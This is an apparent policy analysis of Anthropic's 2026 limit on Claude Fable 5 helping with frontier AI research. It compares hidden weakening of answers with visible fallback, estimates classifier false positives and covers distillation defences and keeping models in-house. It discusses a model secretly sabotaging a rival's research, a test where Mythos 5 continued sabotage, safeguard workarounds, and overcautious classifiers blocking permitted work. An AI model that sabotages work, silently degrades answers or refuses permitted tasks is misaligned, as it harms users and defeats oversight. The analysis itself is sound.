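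Anthropic has some evidence in its favour, since Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models in the company's own tests. But a company's safeguards also include its security, monitoring and control over who uses the model, and Anthropic's record there has a serious gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that the company disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

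Anthropic's lapse means that a company's good reputation can't substitute for comparing its safeguards with those of its rivals. The comparison would have to cover the safeguards that matter if a developer's research speeds up, such as protection against theft of the weights and monitoring of models at work inside the company. One lapse does not show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, which may have had worse ones that they never disclosed.

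The safety case for restriction assumes only that some developers are careless, but a rule that covers everyone also slows the careful ones. If a careful developer falls behind a careless one as a result, the restriction could increase the risk.

### Separating AI research from ordinary programming

Anthropic says its classifiers "narrowly target" frontier development. Few ordinary software companies build pretraining pipelines or design AI chips, but many train smaller models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes building a travel app with a custom-trained system for ranking search results, and fine-tuning CLIP, which links images with text and was a frontier research project five years earlier. Ready worries that a rule covering only today's most advanced techniques will cover common business software in a few years unless someone keeps updating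 it.

The overlap also causes trouble in the other direction, because much of the work at a frontier lab looks like ordinary programming. Anthropic's system card gives four examples of how its staff used Mythos 5. One person had it translate prompts for a safety evaluation, and another had it add an optional setting to two coding tools. A third used it to run an automated evaluation on several versions of a model, which involved renewing a login token and installing missing software. Only the fourth example, an investigation of a new way to steer a model's behaviour, is obviously AI research. A rival could ask for the first three kinds of help without mentioning a frontier model. A classifier will therefore either block many people who are building nothing dangerous or leave a rival with much of the benefit.

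Anthropic estimated that the original version of the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but these may include many of the organisations that study how models are trained. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research would lose help with the AI part of their work. Neyshabur thought concentrating these abilities in one company would slow science and be "net negative for humanity", as Goldman reports.

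Mowshowitz answers such complaints by arguing that without a restricted Fable 5, customers would still be using Opus 4.8 for every request, since Anthropic would never have released Mythos 5 without safeguards. This is convincing for biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic thought the unrestricted model too dangerous to sell, but less so for AI R&D. Anthropic could presumably have released Fable 5 with only the other safeguards. Willison wanted this, writing that it would be better to drop the AI R&D refusals entirely.

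### Pathway 7: a model that undermines a rival's research

The system card also gives a second rationale. Anthropic keeps a numbered list of ways a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. In Pathway 7, the model undermines research at another large AI developer. That developer uses Claude for important work and Claude corrupts some of it, perhaps a safety test, so the developer ends up with a more dangerous model than it realises.

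The proliferation argument depends on the model doing what the rival asks. In Pathway 7, the model secretly does something else, so how careful the rival is matters less. A well-intentioned developer could also be harmed, and might even be a better target if its safety research is valuable.

Anthropic said the limit reduces the Pathway 7 risk, though it did not present that risk as the reason for the limit. It argued that a weaker model gives rivals less incentive to use Claude for major research. It also pointed to its contract terms and to tests suggesting that the model was unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals. Some of the evidence was thin, such as the "very lightweight assessments" Anthropic relied on to conclude that its models would behave much the same when working for another developer. Those models tended to express a more positive view of Anthropic than of its competitors,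 but not to a degree that suggested sabotage.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on records of tasks in which an AI had already started to compromise research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage more often than earlier models had. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written the first steps of the sabotage.

Pathway 7 has two weaknesses as a justification for the limit. First, Anthropic found Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 comparable on most measures of alignment, so sending a rival's request to Opus 4.8 does little to reduce the chance of sabotage on that request. The limit helps only if it leads rivals to use Claude less. Second, Anthropic uses Mythos 5 on a large scale for its own research, where sabotage could do at least as much harm. Anthropic's best answer is that it can monitor its own systems far more closely than a customer's. That difference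 is real, but it also supports giving other developers better monitoring tools or making good monitoring a condition of access.

### Howard's objection

Even if all four premises held, the limit would still let the most capable developer keep accelerating. This was Jeremy Howard's main complaint: he argued that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path" because the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

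The objection is strong because it rests on Anthropic's own concerns. The company says it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, which includes its own research. In the February report, it also warned that automated R&D under human control could upset the balance of power within and between nations. Faster research inside Anthropic also adds to the other forms of acceleration in Section 6.1, because better models give rivals more to distil and study, and give investors more reason to fund those rivals. The limit blocks one way Anthropic speeds up other developers, but its internal use of the model probably increases the others.

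*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Howard's proposal for the reverse policy, under which the lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, but other developers could use the model to catch up and then build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop using its best model for frontier research, and someone would have to check that it had. The policy would also give the most help to developers further behind, including any with poor safeguards. Howard's proposal would reduce the concentration of power but increase proliferation, so it is better as a criticism of Anthropic's policy than as a replacement for it.

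Anthropic's defenders can reply that a few fast-moving developers are still safer than many. Suppose five frontier developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If a restriction keeps one developer away from the frontier, the chance falls to 7.8%. With only one developer left, it would be 2%. Fewer close competitors might also let the leader spend more time on safety.

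This reply works only if the restriction keeps some developers away from the frontier for a meaningful time, which is doubtful if they have good substitutes. The leader also has to remain careful. In the example, a single developer whose risk rose to 10% because it moved faster under less scrutiny would be more dangerous than all five together were before. Someone also has to be able to stop the leader from abusing its position, a danger that the calculation leaves out.

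Above all, the leader has to use its advantage to reduce risk, for instance by slowing down when its safety work falls behind. The record so far is mixed. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that if the world could effectively slow AI development, "that would likely be a good thing". But in August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, even as it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did not plan to release a stronger model, called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE, however, its staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering.

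Anthropic could answer that if it slowed down alone, someone else would take the lead. In the February report, it argued that staying at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that others can copy and gives it credibility with policymakers. That may be right, but the argument is hard to test because almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead would count as good for safety.

### Commercial and safety motives

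Critics thought Anthropic simply wanted to protect its lead. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called the limit one of several "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The timing made this explanation look more plausible, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier.

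Lambert's main evidence was that Anthropic told users when its biology and cybersecurity safeguards took effect, but the first version of the AI R&D limit weakened answers without telling them. Lambert thought a genuine safety rule would have worked like the others. Anthropic removed this difference within two days, and Lambert gave it credit but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Hidden safeguards are harder for a determined rival to probe, so the secrecy may have had a technical reason and is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

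Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's motives were probably mixed and sees nothing wrong with that. A company may legitimately want to stop competitors from using its product to build rival models, and it may also worry that they will be less careful. He objects that Anthropic presented the limit as purely a safety measure and lost trust as a result.

If the four premises hold, the limit reduces risk whatever Anthropic's reasons for it, so a commercial benefit does not prove the safety argument false. But motive still matters for predicting what the company will do when safety and profit conflict, and for deciding how much regulators should defer to its judgment, including under competition law.

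As a third reason, Anthropic's spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding this lead, for example by optimising an adversary's chips. This reason is about which countries should lead, and it would apply even if the adversary's developers were very careful. It would also support giving full access to American and allied developers, whom the June limit blocked along with everyone else.

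### Observations that would reveal the motive

An observation is useful here only if a safety policy and a commercial policy would lead to different behaviour. Exempting academics, for example, reveals little, because a company loses few sales by helping people who can't afford to compete with it. Keeping a strong model off the market is ambiguous too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was too dangerous, because it would accelerate others, or simply because it was specialised for internal work. The following would be more informative:

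| What to look for | If safety comes first | If commercial advantage comes first | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of careful rivals | Rivals with strong safeguards can earn an exemption | They stay blocked, because they are competitors | It announced vetted access for biology and cybersecurity, but no equivalent when it described the AI R&D limit |
| The lab's own use | The lab also limits its own AI R&D when risks rise | Only outsiders face limits | Staff used Model 2 heavily after the company decided not to release it |
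| Safety methods | The lab shares them, even with rivals | It keeps those that give it an edge | It says it publishes most of its technical safety research, including tools for testing models |
| Conditions for ending the limit | The lab says what evidence would lead it to lift the limit | The limit lasts as long as it hurts rivals | It promised more precise classifiers but named no such condition |

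Sharing safety research counts in Anthropic's favour, but it requires relatively little commercial sacrifice. Exempting a careful rival from the restriction would require more, since it would help a competitor build a better product. For such an exemption to be credible, an outside body would have to judge who qualifies, because Anthropic has an interest in finding its rivals careless.

The most convincing test would probably be whether a company limits its own research, because that is where it would give up the most. It could agree, for instance, not to use a new model for capabilities research until an outside evaluator had checked its safeguards, or to devote a fixed share of the computing power it gains to safety. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to confirm that it had kept its promise. The compute check that Anthropic dropped during METR's assessment would have provided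 some of this evidence.

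## Restricting AI research requests in a released model

A company that accepts the safety case can still sell its strong model to outsiders and limit only the model's help with AI research. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then replaced its first method within two days of the release. Both methods covered the same kinds of request but differed in what happened after Anthropic's systems flagged one, and much of the protest was about that difference.

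### The hidden version of June 9

Anthropic described the first version of the restriction on page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card. Fable 5 would still answer requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model, such as Claude), but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness on them, and the limit would "not be visible to the user". Requests involving cybersecurity, biology and distillation would get a visible fallback instead.

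Anthropic gave three examples of how it would do this. Prompt modification changes the user's prompt before it reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activity while it answers, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning alters the model slightly, using little computation, by training a small set of weights and leaving the rest unchanged.

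Developers also use these techniques for ordinary purposes, such as making a model more helpful, but here Anthropic was using them to make a model worse at something without the user's knowledge. Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that this was also more complicated than the approach to biology and cybersecurity, because it altered the model or its input, while the other safeguards passed the request to another model.

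In the rest of the passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic predicted "minimal behavioral impact" outside frontier development and said that Claude would still respond helpfully. It did not describe planting errors in anyone's code, which the critics' word "sabotage" might suggest. But a developer who asks how to spread a training run over a thousand chips and gets a poor plan may still pay for weeks of wasted computing time.

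### Protest and reversal

The protest began within hours. Willison, responding to Ready's post about the passage, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research its maker dislikes. He believed Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention like this. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". He worried that a model might one day silently manipulate a workplace whose use of AI it classified as unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had done nothing like that. Understanding AI reported that other critics feared academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

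Anthropic's assurances were harder to accept because, as Goldman reports, the company had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, earlier in the year in ways that developers said made it worse.

Late on June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would visibly switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson also warned that there might be more false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake) while Anthropic refined its classifiers. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11.

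The next day, the US government put export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning of a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which are separate from the AI research limit. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored access on July 1. The hidden version of the research limit can therefore have been in use for only a few days. Some articles still describe it as a standing feature of the model. *Behold Mythos!*, for example, lists Fable 5 as a model that "degrades its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI", a description that has been out of date since June.

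### How the visible version works

The revised limit covers the same three examples as before: pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure (the software that lets many chips train one model together) and chip design for machine learning. Anthropic says the limit should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

In the apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice, but the Messages API, Anthropic's main programming interface, blocks the request by default. The response includes a machine-readable category, which developers can use in their own code to try another model. They can also ask Anthropic to switch models automatically and record the switch in the response. Some other Claude interfaces always switch to Opus, and developers cannot turn this off.

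The default block is useful in software that runs unattended. A company that has tested its product with Fable 5 may prefer an error to an answer from a model it never tested. If the company opts in to the automatic switch but its program reads only the text of the answer, it could use Opus 4.8 for weeks without noticing, because the fallback is shown in a different part of the response.

A switch to another model can also affect much more than the request that triggered it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by running terminal commands. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

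| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 lost 3.7 of those points, about 70% of the advantage, although only a fifth of its attempts fell back. Those attempts may have included many of the tasks on which the stronger model helps most, or changing models partway through may itself lower performance. Some of the loss could be chance. The figures also reflect all of Fable 5's safeguards combined, so the AI research limit may account for little of the loss. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same, at 80% and 80.3%.

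The number of fallbacks makes it possible to interpret the Terminal-Bench result. If the limit had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen a score of 84.3% and concluded that the model was a little weaker than Mythos 5, unable to learn that the limit had changed its answers in one attempt out of five.

### Effects on the model

Anthropic also considered whether the hidden version was bad for the model itself. The company studies model welfare because it does not rule out that Claude has experiences that matter morally. Early prototypes of the hidden limit made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly and caused apparent distress. The behaviour resembled a pattern Anthropic had seen in Mythos Preview and calls "answer thrashing".

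Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in what the model wrote and in its internal activity. By these measures, Mythos 5 showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the limit than without any limit. Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before the launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns about it.

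These interviews are weak evidence about the model's experience. Anthropic found Mythos 5 unusually sceptical of its own self-reports, and the model repeatedly asked the company to check them against evidence of its internal states. The failures of reasoning matter whether or not the model can suffer, because they show that making a capable model worse at one subject can disturb how it thinks. A company that tries this has to test for damage beyond the restricted subject. It can avoid the problem by handing requests on that subject to a different model.

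### Four ways to restrict a request

Anthropic's two versions are only part of the choice. A company could also rely on its contract alone or refuse flagged requests outright.

| Means | What it prevents | Cost to honest users | How a user would notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | Open use by companies that respect the terms or fear losing their accounts | Uncertainty about what the terms allow | The company sends a warning or suspends the account |
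| Refusal | All help from the model with a flagged request | No answer, and an automated job may stop | At once, from the missing answer and the stated reason |
| Visible fallback | Help beyond what the weaker model can give | A weaker answer, sometimes for the rest of a long task | From a notice in the apps or a record in the API response |
| Hidden weakening | Some of the model's help, and easy feedback for people trying to evade the limit | A weaker answer, time wasted on it, and doubt about other answers | Only by checking the answer against another source |

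A refusal would have given little more protection than a fallback here, because Anthropic was selling Opus 4.8 separately and a rival that was refused could send it the same question. The difference would have been larger only if Opus 4.8 had also been off limits for that subject. In the apps, a refusal would therefore have inconvenienced honest users for very little gain. Interconnects quotes Anthropic as calling a fallback to Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

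A contract is the cheapest method and the only one that depends on what the customer is building, but it does little to stop determined rivals. The other three rely on a classifier that can make mistakes. A company can combine the methods, for instance by using only the contract for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and applying the fallback to everyone else.

### Whether hiding the limit works

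Anthropic had a serious technical reason to hide the limit, because a notice gives feedback to anyone trying to get around the restriction. Suppose that a classifier catches any given wording of a forbidden request 90% of the time, and that each rewording is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷) after seven attempts and 90% after 22. If the fallback is visible, the evader knows immediately which wording worked and can reuse it, whereas a hidden limit lets every wording produce an answer, so the evader has to work out which answers are good.

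In practice, rewordings of a request are not independent, because a good classifier responds to the subject and may catch every version. Hiding the limit still has an advantage, and it could help honest users indirectly. When people find ways around a visible limit, the company may have to widen it, and a wider limit catches more harmless requests. In June, for example, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

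A rival can often detect a hidden limit on a model's help with AI research by testing the model's answers. If Fable 5 writes code for a training run, the rival can measure how fast the code runs and compare it with code from Opus 4.8 or another company's model. Well-funded labs, which the limit is meant to stop, are best able to detect it because they can run such tests routinely. A limit is easiest to hide when an answer is hard to check, such as advice on which of several expensive experiments to try. Those are also the answers a student or small company is most likely to rely on without checking.

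Publishing the policy made it even less effective, because once Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limit in its system card, every frontier developer knew to test for it. Keeping the policy secret would have preserved the advantage of surprise, but the consequences would have been far worse if anyone had found out. Even with the policy published, users could not tell which of their answers Anthropic had weakened.

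This uncertainty also affects requests that were not flagged. Researchers who get a poor answer about training cannot tell whether the model made a mistake, their question was unclear or Anthropic intervened. If they publish a comparison of models, they can't be sure what they measured. The problem would be worst for those studying whether AI can automate AI research, because the limit covers the ability they are studying and would make the model look less capable than it is.

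Hidden errors are also hard for the company to fix. The Understanding AI article reports that on June 10, the biology safeguard sent the question "What is protein?" from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. By the time the article was published, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have found this mistake on its own, but a visible notice lets any affected user report such a mistake, whereas users would have had nothing to report if Fable 5 had quietly given a slightly worse explanation of protein.

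The hidden version also resembled Pathway 7, the danger that Claude secretly undermines a rival's research in pursuit of its own goals. Under the hidden version, Claude secretly gave the rival worse help because Anthropic wanted it to. A rival who noticed strangely poor work could not have told which of the two was the cause, and this makes a misaligned model harder to catch. When Anthropic switched to the visible version, it removed from its discussion of Pathway 7 a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier limit, saying it was no longer relevant.

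The arguments against hiding restrictions are stronger for AI research. Secrecy may be worth more in a field where one successful evasion could kill many people and the answers are hard to test safely. In frontier AI development, it somewhat delays rivals, who can measure the quality of the answers they get, and leaves everyone else unable to trust the model's work.

### Why most flags can be mistakes

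Anthropic expected the original limit to affect 0.03% of traffic, but this figure doesn't show how many flags are correct. When the forbidden activity is very rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong in most of the cases it flags.

In this example, every number except the 0.03% is an assumption. Users send 10 million requests, and the classifier flags 0.03% of them, or 3,000. Of the 10 million requests, 1,000 are attempts at frontier development, and the classifier catches 900 of these. The other 2,100 flags are mistakes, so only 30% of the flags are correct.

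The classifier in this example is very good by ordinary standards. It catches 90% of what it should and wrongly flags only 2,100 of 9,999,000 harmless requests, or 0.021%. It has a poor record on flags because there are almost ten thousand harmless requests for every forbidden one. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common frontier development is:

| Real frontier requests in 10 million | Caught, at 90% | Mistaken flags out of 3,000 | Share of flags that are right |
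|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 2,730 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,100 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 | 90% |

Anthropic's 0.03% figure is compatible with every row. To judge the policy, an outsider would need to know what share of flags is mistaken. The company could estimate that share by having people review a random sample of them.

The effect of a mistaken flag depends on how the lab restricts requests. In the second row, a refusal would leave 2,100 harmless requests unanswered. A visible fallback would give those users an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice, so they could rephrase the question or complain. Hidden weakening would give them worse answers that they believed were Fable 5's best. Relying on the contract alone would produce no mistaken flags, but all 1,000 frontier requests would get full help.

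The mistakes would also be spread unevenly across users. If the 10 million requests came from 50,000 organisations (another assumption), Anthropic's estimate of fewer than 0.1% of organisations would mean that fewer than 50 got most of the 3,000 flags, perhaps 60 or more each. Some of those might be frontier developers, but they would also include university groups that study training. Someone whose work is close to the boundary could hit the limit every day, even though the average user never does.

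Long tasks make this worse because an AI agent may send a hundred requests in one job. If each request in some field has an independent 1% chance of triggering the classifier, the chance that at least one of the hundred is flagged is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the weaker model then finishes the job, as it did on Terminal-Bench, most jobs in that field can lose access to the stronger model at some point, even when few requests are flagged.

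A company could improve on this by acting on a pattern of requests from the same customer, since building a frontier model takes months of work and thousands of questions. A single question about a pretraining pipeline, or an occasional request flagged by mistake, could go through, and only a sustained series would trigger the fallback. This would not help an academic who specializes in pretraining, and a rival could split its work across many accounts, as the distillers that Anthropic caught had done. The company would need to link accounts run by the same customer before it could rely on such a rule.

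### How cautious the classifier should be

In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, and it means that someone who finds a small gap in the classifier often reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

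Anthropic describes this margin only for cybersecurity, but it took a similar approach to Fable 5's new classifiers in general. In the system card, Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner, and promises to make the classifiers more precise later. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

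A large margin is easier to justify for hacking than for AI research. A single working method of attacking a power grid could do great damage, while a single good answer about a pretraining pipeline might save a rival a few hours. The rival's advantage builds up over many answers, so a limit that misses some of them still removes much of the benefit. In the earlier example, suppose a less cautious setting caught 700 of the 1,000 frontier requests instead of 900, but wrongly flagged only 500 harmless requests instead of 2,100. Rivals would get 200 more answers, 1,600 fewer harmless requests would be limited, and 58% of the flags would be right.

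*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic made this change within two months of the model's return, so the original setting had stopped a great deal of work that the company was willing to allow. This doesn't show that the AI research classifier was equally overcautious, but it is a good reason to ask for the same kind of review.

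Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, suggests one way to decide which AI research requests to block. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a jailbreak is. One criterion is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do. That criterion would also be useful for research requests. If Opus 4.8 can answer a question about training infrastructure as well as Fable 5 can, then blocking Fable 5's answer protects nothing, and the classifier should let the question through.

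### Defences against distillation

Anthropic describes its defences against distillation separately from its limit on AI research. The research limit applies when a lab asks Claude to do engineering for its AI research, while the distillation defences apply when a developer collects Claude's outputs on any subject as training data. The two are easy to confuse because both aim to stop other developers from profiting from Claude, and Anthropic justifies both partly by saying that those developers have weaker safeguards.

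Distillers particularly want the reasoning a model produces before its final answer, because it reveals more about how to solve a problem than the answer alone. Companies therefore hide much of it from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an operation that had been extracting protected reasoning from the company's models since at least early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models so that the hidden reasoning could be reproduced, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

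Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026), on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons.

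Lambert had suspected in June that companies could not fully stop the extraction of reasoning without making their models much less intelligent. Anthropic's result suggests that they could at least reduce it greatly. The remaining exchanges could still be useful to a distiller. A cut of 90 to 99% would leave a campaign of 16 million exchanges with 160,000 to 1.6 million.

These defences have an advantage over the AI research limit because few honest customers need Claude's hidden reasoning in bulk, whereas many need help with training models. Anthropic puts the rate of false positives below 0.1%, which should be read with the same caution as the 0.03%. If the rate applies to all legitimate requests, 10 million could produce up to 10,000 mistaken blocks, more than three times the total number of flags in the earlier example. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning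 by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that a customer may have to pay for a wrongly blocked request even without getting a response.

A company can fight distillation without restricting AI research. A classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning, together with checks for linked accounts, can work whether a customer is asking about pretraining or proteins. Neither kind of defence can replace the other, because a distiller can collect answers about law and chemistry without triggering the AI research classifier, and an engineer at a rival lab can get a lot of help with a training run without trying to see how Claude reasoned.

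### The limit since Fable 5

Anthropic has released two more versions of the model since June. According to Anthropic's summary, the September system card for Fable 5.1 describes extra safeguards in areas "such as biology and cybersecurity". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published in November, also mentions strong safeguards in both fields and invites organisations working in them to apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the two configurations differ only in their safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity".

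These summaries give only a short list of examples, so they are poor evidence of whether Anthropic has dropped the AI research limit. The executive summary of the June system card also named only biology and cybersecurity, although the limit was in force and Anthropic described it a few pages later.

Because the June design is visible, an outside developer can test it by sending the current model a few requests about distributed training through the API and seeing whether it blocks them and which category it gives. Repeating the same requests after each release would show whether the boundary had moved. This test would not detect a hidden limit, so it is reliable only if the company keeps its commitment not to return to one.

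## Keeping the strongest model in-house

A classifier leaves outsiders with most of what a strong model can do. A company can instead keep the model for its own work and release it late, only to a few chosen partners, or not at all. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders ever get access.

Keeping the strongest model in-house is a much broader restriction, since it denies outsiders help with law and medicine as well as with pretraining pipelines. It avoids mistaken flags and is also harder to get around, because nobody can reword a forbidden question until it gets through and a rival can't distil a model that it can't query. But an internal model is nearly invisible to anyone trying to judge the policy. Developers could test Fable 5 and see when it fell back to Opus 4.8, whereas they may not even know that an unreleased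 model exists.

### Models that outsiders could not get in 2026

On April 7, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from a policy centre at the University of Maryland, Anthropic had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. It gave access to selected technology partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Cost was also an obstacle to general release. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes Anthropic as calling the model "very expensive" to serve and saying it wanted to make the model much more efficient first.

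*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Two months passed between the April system card and the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, so Amodei was presumably counting from an earlier date, when the company already had the model internally. An outsider who counted from the public announcement would have underestimated the delay by half.

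On June 12, US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said this kind of approval process should not become "the long-term default". Hours later, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline until July 1, so for several days only those few organisations could use either model.

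In September, Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could ever release their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. People who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so the article is better evidence that the debate exists than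 of how many employees are on each side.

Mills also describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and outsiders get products built with them, in fields such as science and mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude, is a rough example. Anyone can read the proof, though almost nobody outside the company can use the model. This arrangement could give the public many of the benefits of a strong model, but outside developers would not have its help and safety researchers could not study it.

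### Gaps a company chooses and gaps others impose

These cases had different causes, and a fair judgment of a company depends on who created the gap.

| Model | Who decided | Main reason given | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Hacking ability, with cost as a further obstacle | Better safeguards and a cheaper model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | A way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Government approval |
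| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Cybersecurity review | Government approval |
| Anthropic's Model 2, August | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Google | Safety concerns | Google's own decision |
| New Anthropic frontier models, November | Anthropic | Classifiers against misuse were not good enough | Better classifiers |

A company is not to blame for a gap in access that the government imposes, but it still decides how to use the model in the meantime. If a rule covers only customers, staff can keep using the model for research. The June restrictions were about hacking, but they also kept outside AI researchers from using the models, which lengthened insiders' head start. A company that regretted this could delay its own research use until outsiders had access, or offer the model to safety researchers the government would approve.

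Government restrictions also need their own justification. O'Brien quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who objected that officials were choosing who got the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models. If Stamos was right, the June restriction on Fable 5 widened the access gap without making anyone safer.

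A company can't responsibly release a model whose safeguards fail, but it does decide how many people work on fixing them. If outside developers wait months for access because only three engineers are working on the safety classifiers, the delay is partly the company's choice. Staffing and deadlines are therefore useful evidence of whether a company wants to close the gap in access.

A security problem can also lead a lab to restrict its own staff, as it did in August when OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. A company that thinks the model itself is dangerous should place new limits on its staff as well as outsiders, so if it limits only outsiders, it must believe that the danger comes from what they would do.

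### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

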